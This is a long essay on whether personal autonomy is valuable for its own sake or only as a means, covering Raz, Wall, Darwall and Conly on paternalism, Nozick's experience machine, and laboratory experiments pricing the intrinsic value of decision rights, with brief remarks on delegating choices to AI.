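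Raz says that the man in the pit is not autonomous because none of his many choices matters, and that the hounded woman is not autonomous because all of hers are about staying alive. An adequate range of options must therefore include some that matter and some that have nothing to do with survival. Wall adds that the man could have fallen into the pit by accident. If bad luck alone can deprive him of a life on his own terms, autonomy takes more than being left alone by other people.

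Raz called the question of how wide the range of options must be "an enormously difficult problem". He suggested that people need options that let them exercise, or decline to develop, all the capacities they have an innate drive to use, such as moving about, using their senses and imagination, feeling affection and occupying their minds. Wall objects that the Old Order Amish, a religious community he considers clearly not autonomous, would pass this test. Raz's list also includes only drives that everyone shares, whereas two people in the same village may need quite different options. Even an adequate range may be worse than another that the person could have had.

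But giving people as many options as possible won't do either. Some options tempt people away from their own plans, the extreme case being the sirens' songs, which Ulysses could not have resisted. People also want to be able to close off options, by marrying for instance, and a law that kept every option open would prevent that. Wall concludes that autonomy depends on the quality of a person's options, which depends partly on whether they appeal to her and partly on whether they are worth taking up. Wall also gives extra weight to options around which someone has already built a life, and thinks it a little worse to lose an option to an unjust threat than to bad luck. So even if autonomy is good, it doesn't follow that the greatest possible amount of it is good.

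Raz argued that in a society that leaves people to find their own work, homes and spouses, nobody can prosper without being good at making these choices. He did not think that people in every society need autonomy to live well. His argument is persuasive but limited, because it leaves open whether people did any worse, other things being equal, in villages where sons took over their fathers' trades and parents arranged the marriages. It also comes close to making autonomy a means, like knowing how to drive in a town with no buses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, attempts to spell out the conditions of autonomy tend to invite scepticism about whether it is valuable for all people without qualification, and Raz explicitly qualifies his claim.

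### Worthwhile ends

Raz put a second condition on the value of autonomy. "Autonomy is valuable only if exercised in pursuit of the good", he wrote, and autonomy requires only that morally acceptable options be available. He gives the example of a man who wants to spend his time counting pebbles on a beach. People pursue goals because they believe there is a reason to, so the man must think there is something good about counting pebbles. But there isn't, so counting them doesn't satisfy his desire to do something worthwhile, even if he chose it freely.

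Wall thinks this is largely correct but adds two caveats. First, the man might want to count pebbles without thinking he has any reason to, and perhaps getting what one wants is worth a little in itself. Second, the *opportunity* to count pebbles could do him some good if he turns it down for something better, at least when his other options are all good. The second caveat concedes a little to Hurka's point about the nine noes. But Wall doesn't extend it to long lists of worthless options, so it wouldn't show that the employee benefits from having many lower salaries to choose from.

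Wall disagrees with Raz about immoral options. His example is Bernard Williams's version of the painter Gauguin's life, which Williams did not claim was historically accurate. Gauguin abandons his family and goes to Polynesia to paint his masterpieces. Raz's statement implies that Gauguin could have had all the autonomy worth having without the option of leaving. Wall replies that Gauguin had already given much of his life to painting, so a life on his own terms may have required that option, although leaving was wrong. The family's claims against him still stand, and he had no right to the option. But what he pursued was good, even if he pursued it in a bad way.

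This objection is compatible with Raz's main condition, that autonomy is valuable only in pursuit of the good, because great paintings are worth pursuing. But it undermines the further inference that people need only morally acceptable options. *Autonomy and Orthonomy* goes further than Raz and makes the condition part of the definition of autonomy, arguing that governing oneself always depends on the capacity to govern well. This makes it hard to describe a clear-headed, independent villain, who seems to have autonomy and misuse it.

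Autonomy could be good for its own sake even if it is worth nothing to the pebble counter, because its value could depend on people choosing worthwhile things without coming entirely from those things. In Hurka's account of Mill's higher pleasures, an activity and the pleasure taken in it may each be worth little alone but a great deal together. Hurka explains that we can either credit the extra value to the combination or say that each part becomes more valuable when joined with the other, and the total is the same. Likewise, a worthwhile career that a person has chosen may be better than the same career assigned to her, even if choosing adds nothing to counting pebbles. Raz's condition therefore leaves autonomy with conditional value, much as Aristotle may have thought that independence improves an activity only if the activity is already worth doing.

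### Autonomy or its usual benefits

Raz's two stories can't show that autonomy is good in itself. The man in the pit is bored and the hounded woman is terrified, so we would pity them whatever we thought about autonomy. Raz uses the stories to show what autonomy requires. To show that it is good in itself, we still need cases in which a person lacks autonomy and nothing else.

Wall imagines a woman with few or no options who happens to have just the life she wants. He uses a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen to describe her: she gets things because she would have chosen them, but she never does the choosing. Her family, for example, might have studied her tastes and arranged her work, house and holidays to suit them. Wall thinks her life lacks something, and quotes David Enoch's suggestion that a life is especially a person's own when her values shape it because her choices do. This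 woman's values shape her life through other people.

Marc Wilcox's *The Intrinsic Value of Liberty for Non-Human Animals* (2021) gives a similar case about Florence, a horse who lives on a nature reserve. A devoted ranger plans every minute of her day so that she always has the food, exercise and company she wants, and she never decides anything. Wilcox thinks she is worse off for it, and concludes that opportunities to determine one's own life are good in themselves, for animals as well as people. A horse is a good test in one way, because she presumably doesn't resent the ranger or feel insulted by his timetable.

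But Wilcox also points out that a free horse would form more specific desires, such as to swim in *that* lake, or to spend time with this horse and not with that one. The ranger can't satisfy desires that Florence has never had the chance to form. If Wilcox is right, Florence is missing out on a richer set of wants and satisfactions, which is one of the usual benefits of freedom, and our unease about her may be only about that loss. The same doubt applies to the woman with the considerate family, where our unease may also come from suspecting that the family will sometimes get it wrong, or that she will be helpless when they die.

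People's reluctance to hand over their important decisions may have a similar explanation. *Our unwillingness to delegate our important choices to others* argues that this reluctance doesn't show that we should let people choose for themselves when they think others would get better results for them. Whatever we value about choosing, we can pursue it on the many occasions when we choose at least as well as anyone else. The value of using one's reason doesn't settle the matter either, since thinking things through doesn't require real options and even a slave can do it.

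Wall's best example is a person who believes that she has several options, thinks hard about them and picks the one that seems best, when it was in fact the only one she could have had. Wall says that when she learns the truth, she will judge that her choice lacked something significant. A lack of the usual benefits can't explain her judgement, because she used her reason, made up her own mind and got what she would have got anyway. But she also had a false belief about her own life, and she may only mind having been wrong. That worry doesn't apply to the woman whose family arranges everything, because she knows exactly how her life works.

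Each case is open to a different doubt, so the fact that they support the same conclusion carries some weight. Many readers who set aside boredom, fragility and deception will still think the contented woman lacks something, but much less than they first thought. Laboratory experiments can hold the rewards of a choice fixed more strictly than any story can, although they involve far smaller choices. Judging by the cases alone, autonomy probably has some value in itself, but most of what we value in it is what it usually brings.

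### The experience machine

Nozick also devised a famous thought experiment about what a good life needs. Suppose a machine could stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank. Most people don't want to plug in for life, and they conclude that pleasure isn't the only thing that matters. The missing good may seem to be autonomy.

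The details of Nozick's experience machine don't fit that diagnosis very well. Its users choose their experiences from a large catalogue and come out every two years to choose more, which gives them more say over what will happen to them than most of us have. If the prospect still repels us, the reason must be something other than a lack of choice. Hurka says the users lack real knowledge, achievement and attachments to other people. Their beliefs about their situation are mostly false, and they never achieve any of their goals. Contact with reality also made the difference in Moore's example of the person who enjoys the company of imaginary friends for ever.

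A defender of autonomy can reply with a distinction Wall takes from Joel Feinberg, between autonomously choosing a life and continuing to make one's own decisions within it. Mill's example was women who freely entered polygamous marriages and thereby, as he saw it, gave up their freedom. Someone who plugs in for good would be in the same position. But this reply assumes that the machine follows a script. Suppose one machine plays experiences like films, and another, equally pleasant, lets its users decide what to do in an unreal world, as in a game. Neither gives any contact with reality, so if the second seems better, autonomy is probably the reason. It does seem better, although it would still be a poor place to spend a life.

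The value of achievement also gives autonomy some support. Hurka defines achievement as making the world match a goal that one has formed, so only an agent can achieve anything. But Clara, the nurse with only one job open to her, can achieve just as much as Rosa by looking after her patients well. The value of achievement is therefore a reason to want goals of one's own and a real world to pursue them in, but only a weak reason to want nine other careers to choose from.

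Some people would like to plug into the experience machine. If a good life consists in getting what one wants, the machine is best for them, and Jenny does well to let someone else run her life. Hurka notes that many philosophers reject this conclusion about the machine because they think knowledge and achievement are good even for people who don't want them. Anyone who agrees can't use Jenny's contentment alone to dismiss the claim that she is missing something, but they still need a reason to think autonomy is good in the same way.

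## Autonomy as a means or as a right

Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, would have seen nothing odd in Jenny's wish for someone else to run her life. Bentham held that pleasure is the only thing good for its own sake. Running one's own life isn't itself a pleasure, so it can be good only as a means to pleasure. If Jenny gets more pleasure from having someone look after her, then in his view she loses nothing by giving up control of her life.

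Darwall (2006), in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, explains how a follower of Bentham can still value autonomy. People may be good at finding what pleases them, and they may also enjoy finding it. Either way, autonomy is valuable only for the pleasure it brings, and the same amount of pleasure from a hot bath would be worth just as much.

The reasoning is sound if pleasure is the only good, but anyone who would refuse the experience machine probably doubts that pleasure is the only good. Such a person can still think that autonomy is only a means. She might count friendship, knowledge and achievement as good in themselves, and think that we should run our own lives because we get more of those things that way. Her case for autonomy would then depend on whether people who run their own lives do get more of them.

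### Knowing one's own interests

The traditional argument for autonomy as a means is that people choose well for themselves because they know their own interests best. Philosophers often credit this argument to Mill, but the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in a review of *Against Autonomy* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, points out that Mill never quite said it. Mill said that each person cares most about his own well-being and knows his own feelings and circumstances best. Someone can know these things and still choose badly, as when a man knows how much he dreads being poor in old age but saves nothing.

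Even the stronger claim would support autonomy only where people know best. According to Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein's paper "Liberal AI" describes programs that could identify a chooser's biases and missing information, and predict what she will want next year, better than she could. They would steer her towards better choices but leave her free to refuse. If freedom of choice is justified by the chooser's knowledge, however, the freedom to refuse loses value as the programs improve, because each refusal is more likely to be a mistake.

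In "Is More Choice Better Than Less?" (1982), Dworkin argued that extra options can make a person worse off. Comparing options takes time, money and worry. A new option can also bring pressure from other people to take it, and it makes a person responsible for turning it down. Standard microeconomics assumes that extra options can't make anyone worse off. Pomona College's *Dworkin on Choice*, a set of course notes on the essay, gives the reasoning for this assumption, which is that people who want the new option are better off and people who don't can decline it and be no worse off.

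One of Dworkin's cases is prenatal testing. Parents once had no decision to make about having a child with Down's syndrome. Now that a test can detect the condition and the law allows abortion, other people may treat the child's condition as something the parents chose. A couple who would have had the child anyway can still do so, but it is now a decision. An extra option can therefore change people's situation even if they ignore it. Many couples are glad of the test, and Dworkin claims only that more choice is *sometimes* worse.

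### Medicine and cigarettes

Doctors need a patient's informed consent before they operate, and the common explanation is that patients' autonomy is valuable in itself. James Stacey Taylor disputes this in *Practical Autonomy and Bioethics* (2009). *On Taylor's Justification of Medical Informed Consent* (2012) summarises his position as the view that consent matters because autonomy is valuable as a means to other goods.

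On Taylor's account, a person loses autonomy over a decision if someone shapes the information she relies on to get her to make a particular decision, she doesn't realise how, and it works. For example, a patient loses autonomy over whether to take a drug if her doctor gets her to agree by playing down its side effects. Taylor's best explanation of why autonomy is useful is that it lets people act on their own desires and goals. He leaves open whether acting on them matters because it adds to well-being or is valuable in its own right. If it is valuable in its own right, his view is hard to tell apart from the one he rejects.

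Taylor also thinks that anyone who values autonomy should generally want people to have more choices, and should therefore oppose laws against selling organs. Dworkin (2009), in his review of *Practical Autonomy and Bioethics*, replies that laws against theft reduce people's choices too. Dworkin supports a market in kidneys, but he thinks the case for one depends on how many more kidneys it would provide, who would get them, and whether buyers would exploit sellers. Anyone who values autonomy only as a means has to check the results this way in each case.

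If autonomy has only instrumental value, we have good reason to override a person's wishes when they would lead to harm. Dive (2019) counts this as an advantage in the conference talk *The value of autonomy*. But we can have such a reason even if autonomy is good in itself, since other goods may outweigh it. Dive also explains autonomy's value by calling it a vital component of human flourishing, and a component is part of a thing rather than a means to it, as a slow movement is part of a symphony. This sounds closer to Mill's view, as Darwall reads him, that autonomy is part of a person's happiness.

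Conly goes much further in *Against Autonomy* (2013). She writes that autonomy is "not all that valuable", and that a democratic government should ban cigarettes and trans fats, make restaurants serve smaller portions, and require people to save more and borrow less. She compares these laws to grabbing the arm of a man who is about to drink antifreeze because he thinks it is a sports drink and won't believe a warning. Conly thinks many ordinary choices are like his, because research in psychology and economics shows that nearly everyone makes the same sorts of mistakes and that explaining the facts often doesn't help. About a fifth of American adults smoked when she wrote, and she thought most of them probably wished they didn't.

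Most people accept this kind of interference for seat belts and prescription drugs, and look for a rule that would keep it from going further. Conly argues that no such rule works. A tax that makes cigarettes unaffordable has the same effect as a ban. If we may protect someone from a fatal crash this afternoon, it is unclear why we may not protect him from a fatal cancer in thirty years. She concludes that we may interfere whenever the benefits outweigh the burdens, including the psychological burden on the people subject to it.

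The antifreeze case doesn't support quite so much. The man wants a sports drink, so grabbing his arm helps him get what he wants. Conly's laws are also meant to serve people's own goals, and they might well serve those of a smoker who has tried to quit four times. Dworkin's review lists people whose goals they wouldn't serve, including cancer patients who refuse chemotherapy so that they can still have children, and Robert Jackson, the US Supreme Court justice who ignored warnings that his work would shorten his life. These people know the risks and care more about something else. It is hard to write a law that separates them from people who are making a mistake.

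Dworkin also objects that Conly treats liberty as one more thing to produce, alongside health. She says that if liberty is part of happiness, the best way to promote it overall may sometimes be to restrict it in particular cases. But a government that bans large sugary drinks promotes health, not liberty. We can also care about a value by honouring it rather than promoting it. People who believe in democracy, for example, don't take the vote away from the badly informed, even if elections would go better without them.

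### An expert who is always right

Governments often don't know better than their citizens, which may explain much of the resistance to Conly. To test whether autonomy is only a means, we need to imagine an adviser who always does know better. The philosopher James Griffin imagined a personal despot who could give him more pleasant experiences than he could get for himself, and said he would still want to be his own master. But a despot might change what a person values as well as how she pursues it. Mikhail Valdman proposed a better test, in which a committee of experts takes a person's goals and values as they are and makes the final decisions about how she should act on them. Valdman thinks she should accept this arrangement, since many of us already let someone else manage our money.

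But there are some goals that nobody else can reach for her. The committee might write a better apology to her sister than she could, but then it wouldn't be her apology. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, lists letting the software write texts to a partner, a dating profile or a personal essay with little input from the user as a pattern of "disempowerment". Users may care about this too. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that people who worried that automation would make life less exciting or fulfilling were less willing to hand tasks to AI. Still, a good committee would know that apologies are different and would leave them to her.

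She probably loses very little by handing over the rest, such as her pension, her insurance and the choice of a dentist. As Mill warned, her judgement may weaken for lack of use, and she may become less sure of what she wants, but the committee could limit both losses by giving her some practice. The unease we felt about the woman whose family arranged everything for her remains, though it is faint for pensions and stronger for marriage or a career.

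*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) considers a similar offer from an AI vastly more intelligent than the average person. It describes a catch-22 in which we must give up either our freedom or a better life, and it calls someone who accepts the offer a "slave". That word is too strong for a person who can dismiss the AI at any time and go back to making her own decisions, even if they are worse.

Suppose instead that the town council appoints the committee without asking her. The committee makes the same decisions, and her life goes just as it would have if she had appointed it herself. Most people would object much more strongly to this arrangement. She would resent it because she thought the council had no right to do it, so her resentment can't fully explain the objection.

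A similar contrast arises in medicine. Walker (2020), in *Value of choice*, argues that philosophers who explain the value of patient choice focus on the act of choosing, but that sometimes the opportunity to choose is what matters. A patient who tells the surgeon to decide and a patient whom the surgeon never asks both go without choosing a treatment, but only the second has grounds for complaint.

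### A claim on other people

Darwall explains complaints of this sort with the example of a middle-aged woman who has moved back in with her parents and can't stop them urging her to eat her broccoli. Parents of a small child may think only of what is good for the child. The grown daughter can object in two ways. She can argue that she would be better off deciding for herself what to eat. If she convinces her parents, they will have a reason to stop, since they want her to be well. Or she can tell them to stop because it is up to her. She is making a claim on them, and her right to make it doesn't depend on whether broccoli would do her good.

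Suppose the parents have already considered how much a grown woman benefits from running her own life, and concluded that she would still be better off eating her greens. Darwall thinks they would almost certainly be mistaken. Even if they were right, he says, they would have had "one or two thoughts too many". Their pestering is wrong mainly because it fails to respect her authority over her own life.

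Autonomy can be both a benefit to a person and something she demands of others, and the two give people different reasons. Suppose you could shock Brian out of meddling in Clare's life by meddling in Anna's in exactly the same way. If meddling is simply a bad thing to have in the world, you have no reason to leave Anna alone, because there will be one case of it whatever you do. But if Anna has a claim against you that you not meddle, you have a reason to leave her alone whatever Brian does.

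A claim also makes people answerable to the person who has it. If the parents carry on, anyone may blame them, but the daughter has special standing to complain, and she is the one they would apologise to. She can also give up the claim by asking her mother to take charge of her diet. That explains why a committee wrongs her if the council appointed it but not if she did.

Expertise doesn't give anyone this authority. Darwall contrasts claims with testimony. If a witness tells you that the bank is shut, you have a reason to believe it only to the extent that the witness is reliable. The daughter's demand isn't evidence about broccoli, so it is no weaker if she knows nothing about nutrition. An adviser's greater knowledge may give her reason to believe the advice, but it doesn't give the adviser authority over what she does.

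Darwall's account can't explain what is missing from the life of Raz's man in the pit if he fell in by accident, because nobody has wronged him. It also seems to give Jenny no reason to run her own life, although Darwall does think that a person can fail to respect herself by always deferring to others. It has trouble with small children and animals too, because they can't make demands or hold anyone responsible. Darwall accepts that we owe them respect and says that the account in this paper is too crude on that point. He thinks the value of autonomy goes beyond its contribution to well-being, though he doesn't deny that it is part of well-being.

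Kant used the word "autonomy" differently. He defined autonomy of the will as "the property of the will by which it is a law to itself", whatever the properties of the things it wants. This does not require having many careers to choose from. A shopkeeper who gives honest change because he wants a good reputation is acting for the sake of a result. If he gives it because he accepts a principle that he could will everyone to follow, he is exercising autonomy of the will, and he could do so even if he had inherited the shop and could never leave it.

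According to Darwall, we assume autonomy in Kant's sense whenever we demand autonomy in the everyday sense. When the daughter tells her parents to stop, she assumes that they can do so simply because she has the right to ask, even if they still believe that the best outcome is for her to eat the broccoli. She must therefore think that they can act on a reason that doesn't come from the value of any result. The argument shows what people commit themselves to when they make demands, but not that the demands are valid. Darwall makes a longer argument for their validity in his book *The Second-Person Standpoint*.

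### Refusing treatment

Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, people in England and Wales do not count as unable to make a decision merely because the decision is unwise. A competent adult there may refuse a blood transfusion that would save his life. Dworkin doubts that consequentialists, who judge acts and rules only by how good their results are, can justify such an absolute right. Doctors could sometimes do more for a patient's health, and even for his future autonomy, by overruling him.

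*The Euthyphro Dilemma, Assisted Dying, and a Virtue Ethics Approach to Autonomy*, a recent article, defends the right to refuse treatment while treating autonomy as a means. On this view, effective agency is what matters, understood much as Hurka understands it. The article argues that refusing treatment may cut a person's agency short, but forcing treatment on her won't make her agency effective either, and the psychological damage would outweigh even the good of saving her life. That must be true of some patients, but it is hard to believe of all of them. And if the damage were the only objection, a doctor would have no reason not to treat a sleeping patient who had refused, provided the patient never found out. Most people would think the doctor had wronged the patient, and Darwall's account explains why.

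A consequentialist can hold that it is good in itself, and not only as a means, for people to live as they choose, and try to bring about as much of this as possible. She will then let people make imprudent choices about their own lives and give no weight to what others want for them. If a young man wants to leave a strict religious community, it won't matter how many of his neighbours want him to stay, unless his leaving would seriously harm them.

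Someone who wants to bring about as much autonomy as possible will still disagree with most defenders of rights about when to interfere. Suppose she could stop a runaway trolley from killing five people by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. People who say she mustn't often appeal to the man's autonomy. But the five people want to go on with their lives too, so she should push him to achieve her aim. Some consequentialists conclude that the objection to pushing rests on the difference between doing harm and allowing it, not on autonomy. They may still want strong legal rights over one's own body, because such rights have good results.

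Darwall could accept much of this. He uses his own example of interfering with one person to protect another to make the same point, that valuing autonomy as an outcome doesn't forbid you to violate it. He would add that the man on the bridge can tell the woman behind him that she has no right to push him. The five can call to her for help, and perhaps she ought to give it, but the threat to their lives comes from the trolley, which can't respond to demands.

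### Who stands behind the machine

In Darwall's view, a demand makes sense only if it is addressed to someone who can accept it, act on it and take responsibility for doing so, which a trolley or a boiler can't do. The instrumental view and the claim view therefore lead to different questions about technology. If autonomy is only a means, we need to know whether a machine gets better results than the person would. When it does, the results give no reason to prefer the person's own choice. A driver has good reason to follow a navigation program that always finds the quicker route, and she would have the same sort of reason to follow a program that was better than she is at choosing pensions or jobs.

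If autonomy is a right, a machine's good decisions don't show that the right has been respected, and the duty to respect it falls on people. If a hospital fits a patient with a locked pump that gives her a drug she has refused, she can reproach the staff who set it but not the pump, and the staff can't defend themselves by saying the dose was right. Likewise, a family has a grievance if its supplier cuts off its water out of spite, but a burst pipe is just bad luck.

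People with a grievance may struggle to find somebody who can answer it. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) warns that a human supervisor who has a great deal of work, or is under great pressure to finish it, may simply approve whatever an automated system recommends. A person can still complain to the supervisor about a decision, but a supervisor without the time or information to question the system can't do much with the complaint. The same paper points out that users may take a chatbot's advice for neutral information and absorb its built-in values without noticing. Perhaps no one chose those values deliberately, but users can still ask the company that released the chatbot to answer for them.

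On the claim view, replacing the hospital's pump with a more accurate one would not resolve the patient's complaint. She needs a member of staff who will listen to her refusal and can switch the pump off. A patient who asks for the same pump, understands what it does and can have it removed at any time has no complaint against anyone, however many decisions it makes for her.

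## Experiments on whether people value control for its own sake

A woman who would rather choose her own pension than leave it to a committee may expect to choose better, or she may simply want to be the one who chooses. Stories about infallible committees rule out the first motive by assumption, but readers may not accept the assumption. Economists instead pay people for real decisions in a laboratory, work out how much each decision is worth in earnings, and test whether people give up more than that to keep it.

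### Putting a price on control

Bartling, Fehr and Herz devised a way to do this in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2013), published in *Econometrica* in 2014. Students play in pairs. One, the principal, starts with the right to make a decision and may hand it over to the other, the agent. The decision concerns a project that comes in two versions. If it succeeds, one version pays the principal 220 points and the agent 190, and the other pays the principal 190 and the agent 220. If it fails, each gets 100. Whoever makes the decision picks the version and an "effort", which is just a number from 0 to 100 that sets the percentage chance of success. An effort of 50 costs 25 points and an effort of 40 costs 16, and only the decision-maker pays.

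The experimenters ask the principal for the lowest effort by the agent at which she would hand over the decision, before she knows what effort he has chosen. If his effort is at least that high, he gets the decision. Whatever effort she expects from him, she does best to name the level at which keeping the decision and handing it over are equally attractive to her. The experimenters would learn little from only observing whether she kept the decision, since she might keep it just because she expected the agent to choose a low effort.

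Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, give an example. A principal would choose her favourite version and an effort of 50 if she kept the decision, and she sets the agent's minimum effort at 40. She has now treated these two prospects as equally attractive:

- If she keeps the decision, she has an even chance of 195 points or 75 (that is, 220 or 100, less the 25 points her effort costs).
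- If she hands it over to an agent who just meets her minimum, she has a 40 per cent chance of 190 points and a 60 per cent chance of 100.

Later the experimenters show her the same two prospects as plain lotteries, mixed in with eighteen others, without mentioning projects or agents or telling her that the lotteries come from her own choices. For each lottery she names the smallest certain payment she would accept in its place. The computer then makes a random offer. She gets the offer if it is at least as high as the payment she named and plays the lottery if it isn't, so she gains nothing by exaggerating. Suppose she names 140 points for the lottery that came from keeping the decision and 160 for the one that came from handing it over. She had found the two equally attractive when keeping the decision also meant having control, so control must have been worth 20 points to her.

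The method is clever because the two parts of the experiment are meant to differ only in control, which is present in the game and absent from the lotteries. The principal's dislike of risk affects both parts. So does her concern for the other player, since each lottery also pays another participant what the agent would have received.

In Zurich, 69 principals played ten versions of the game with different payoffs. On average, they priced the lotteries that came from handing over the decision 16.7 per cent higher than those from keeping it, and the gap was positive in all ten games. Of the principals, 83 per cent put a positive value on control, while 16 per cent put a negative value on it and would apparently have paid to give up the decision.

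When Bartling and colleagues doubled all the payoffs and costs, the value of control roughly doubled too, so people weren't adding a small fixed sum for the pleasure of deciding. Principals valued control least when they and their agents wanted different versions of the project, and more when their interests were close or identical. If people valued control because they habitually distrust others, or because they enjoy getting their own way at another person's expense, the pattern should be the opposite. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people are more comfortable making a decision that is also good for the other person.

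They also checked whether something other than a taste for control could produce the gap. The principals didn't seem to have an irrational faith in outcomes they had a hand in, since 91 per cent would pay nothing to roll the dice that settled their own payoffs. Nor does the gap seem to arise because giving up a decision feels like a loss, since the principals who were most averse to losses in a separate test didn't value control more. The last possibility was spite. A principal keeps the decision only when the agent has offered too little effort, and she might punish him by choosing a low effort herself, which would make her own lottery worse. But the gap was widest where principals had asked for the most effort, whereas spite should have made it widest where they had asked for the least, because an agent who fails to meet even a very low minimum gives the most offence.

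The lotteries for which principals were willing to give up the decision had an expected value 7.1 per cent higher, on average, than the lotteries they faced if they kept it, so the result doesn't depend entirely on how people value lotteries.

### Replacing the agent with a computer

A principal who keeps the decision carries out her own choice, avoids being subject to the agent's choice, and determines what the agent receives. Bartling and colleagues could not tell which of these she was paying for. Ferreira and colleagues repeated the experiment with students in France and Japan and varied the agent. Some principals faced another person, as in Zurich. Others faced a computer program that always picked the version better for the agent's side and chose its effort at random. A third group faced the same program, but it acted for a person who made no decisions and received the agent's payoff.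 The analysis covers 274 principals, 142 in France and 132 in Japan.

| If the principal hands over the decision, it goes to | What she could be paying for | Value of control in France (points) | Value of control in Japan (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Self-reliance, power, independence from another person | 41 | 19 |
| A computer acting for a passive person | Self-reliance, power | 42 | 31 |
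| A computer, with no other person involved | Self-reliance | 37 | 41 |

A principal who faces only a computer isn't escaping another person's will or imposing her own, so Ferreira and colleagues attribute all her reluctance to delegate to self-reliance, the wish to carry out her own decision. They measure a desire for power by the change when a passive person's payoff is also at stake, which was an increase of 6 points in France and a decrease of 9 in Japan. Replacing the program with a person who makes his own decisions should then reveal a desire for independence, but it led to a decrease of 1 point in France and 12 in Japan.

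None of these differences was statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The effect of self-reliance was easily significant, at 36.5 points in France and 40.9 in Japan, and it was the only motive that Ferreira and colleagues could detect in either country, though they had expected to find all three. They also ran extra treatments to test whether principals simply disliked leaving things to a random device, and found no sign that they did.

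The sums are small (36.5 points came to about 90 euro cents), but the finding matters for the family with the well. If people mainly dislike being subject to other people's decisions, a water supply run entirely by machines should bother them less than one run by a company, but if they want to carry out their own decisions, both should bother them equally.

### Bidding for a card

In *Decision Rights*, Neri and Rommeswinkel (2018) reached a different answer in an experiment with 244 students in Cologne. Their players also work in pairs, and one player in each pair bids for the right to pick a card. Each box holds two cards. For each player, one card is green and pays well, and the other is red and pays badly. When the bidder makes her bid, she doesn't know which card is green for her. If she wins, she pays a fee, sees which card is green for her and picks. If she loses, her partner picks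 from another box, knowing only which card is better for himself.

Suppose a green card pays 75 points and a red one 25. The winner is sure of 75, while the loser has an even chance of either, worth 50 on average. A bidder who cares only about average earnings should bid 25, and one who dislikes risk should bid somewhat more. Neri and Rommeswinkel estimated each student's dislike of risk from separate lottery questions. Even after allowing for it, the students bid about 11 points too much on average, around a fifth of the difference between the two payoffs.

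Neri and Rommeswinkel then removed the possible motives one at a time. In half the rounds of the standard game, the partner got 70 points whichever card the bidder picked, so winning gave her no power over him, but bids were no lower. In another treatment, the winner's box held a single card, which was always green for her. Winning gave her no choice, but it still kept the partner from picking for her. Students overbid by about as much as they did for a real choice. The researchers concluded that most students were paying to keep somebody else from interfering with their earnings. This motive best explained the behaviour of between 56 and 77 per cent of bidders, depending on the treatment and how interference was measured.

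A difference in design might explain the disagreement. In the French and Japanese experiment, principals choose a version and an effort before they learn who will have the decision, so each has a definite plan to carry out. The Cologne bidders don't yet know which card they will want. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that the desire to carry out a decision already made may crowd out the dislike of interference, whereas the mere prospect of choosing does not. In everyday life, too, someone who has planned a garden in detail will probably mind more if a contractor takes over than someone who has only decided to have a garden.

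These results could also reflect how the motives were measured. In both studies, the motive that appeared strongest was the one the experimenters never managed to remove. A principal could always carry out her own decision, whoever the agent was, and a winning bidder was always protected from her partner. To estimate the strength of these motives, the researchers had to compare behaviour in a game with answers to questions about plain lotteries. Any other difference between playing a game and valuing a lottery, such as the excitement of bidding, would therefore be counted as part of that motive. Neri and Rommeswinkel accept that their estimate may include such effects, but think it unlikely that they explain the whole result, because a bidding game and a delegation game both produced it. One test would be to run the Cologne auction with a computer as the partner. If students still overbid,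 dislike of interference by another person couldn't be the reason.

In all three studies, people gave up some money to keep control of a decision. The studies don't establish why, and the reason matters because wanting to do things oneself and wanting to be free of other people's interference support different conclusions about depending on machines.

### A psychological need

The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan offer an explanation of why people might want control. Their self-determination theory holds that everybody has basic psychological needs for autonomy, competence (being able to do things well) and relatedness (being close to other people). Needs are more than strong wants. According to *Clarifying Eudaimonia and Psychological Functioning to Complement Evaluative and Experiential Well-Being*, something is a need only if satisfying it directly makes people feel better, frustrating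 it makes them feel worse, and satisfying it for years helps them function well.

Autonomy here means endorsing what one does, and *Retaining a Multicultural Nursing Workforce* distinguishes this from independence. A nurse who follows the hospital's procedure because she thinks it is good is autonomous. A man who refuses all help because he is ashamed to ask for it is independent but may not be autonomous. This standard is easier to meet than Raz's because it doesn't require a range of options. Clara, who became a nurse because the hospital was the only employer in town, meets it if she wholeheartedly endorses her work.

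The theory therefore fits the laboratory results less well than it might seem to. Bartling and colleagues mention the need for autonomy as one possible reason people value control. But a principal who sets her own terms and hands over the decision when the agent meets them has endorsed the handover. It isn't obvious that she has lost any autonomy in Deci and Ryan's sense, so the need for autonomy doesn't explain why she would pay to avoid handing over.

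Yu, Levesque-Bristol and Maeda (2017) note that some researchers doubt autonomy matters as much for well-being outside the West. *Disentangling Autonomy-Supportive and Psychologically Controlling Parenting* (Bradshaw, Duineveld and colleagues, 2024) tested the theory across cultures by combining data on 126,423 people. It found a correlation of 0.30 (margin of error 0.26 to 0.33) between children's well-being and parents' support for their autonomy, such as giving reasons for rules and taking the child's wishes seriously. That would account for about 9 per cent of the differences in well-being between children. The correlation may arise partly because parents find it easier to trust a cheerful and sensible child with decisions. The study also measured how parents treat their children, which is different from whether people control their own pension or water.

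### Valued and valuable

Economists call the 20 points in the example the "intrinsic value" of the decision to the principal, meaning how much she would give up for it beyond what it earns her. This describes what she values, and people can value merely useful things for their own sake, as misers value money. So even if most people value control for its own sake, it takes a further argument to show that control is good in itself.

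If a good life consists in getting what one wants, control is good for anyone who wants it for its own sake, and the experiments come close to measuring how good it is for them. But on that view control in itself does not benefit the 16 per cent of Zurich principals who put a negative value on it, and the experience machine thought experiment has already given reason to doubt the view.

A preference for control is evidence that control is valuable in itself only if the preference isn't a mistake, and it could be one. A student who has learned that things usually go better when she handles them herself may keep guarding her decisions in a laboratory, where doing so costs her money. People whose interests matched their agents' valued control more, which counts against the idea that this habit is a suspicion of others. It doesn't count against a general habit of doing things oneself, which is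 roughly what Ferreira and colleagues found.

The principals saw the two prospects side by side and could revise their choices before confirming them, so they weren't choosing impulsively. But nobody told them later how much they had given up for control. A more revealing experiment would show each principal the gap between her two prices and ask whether she wanted to change her mind. If most people still kept control, it would be harder to call the preference a mistake.

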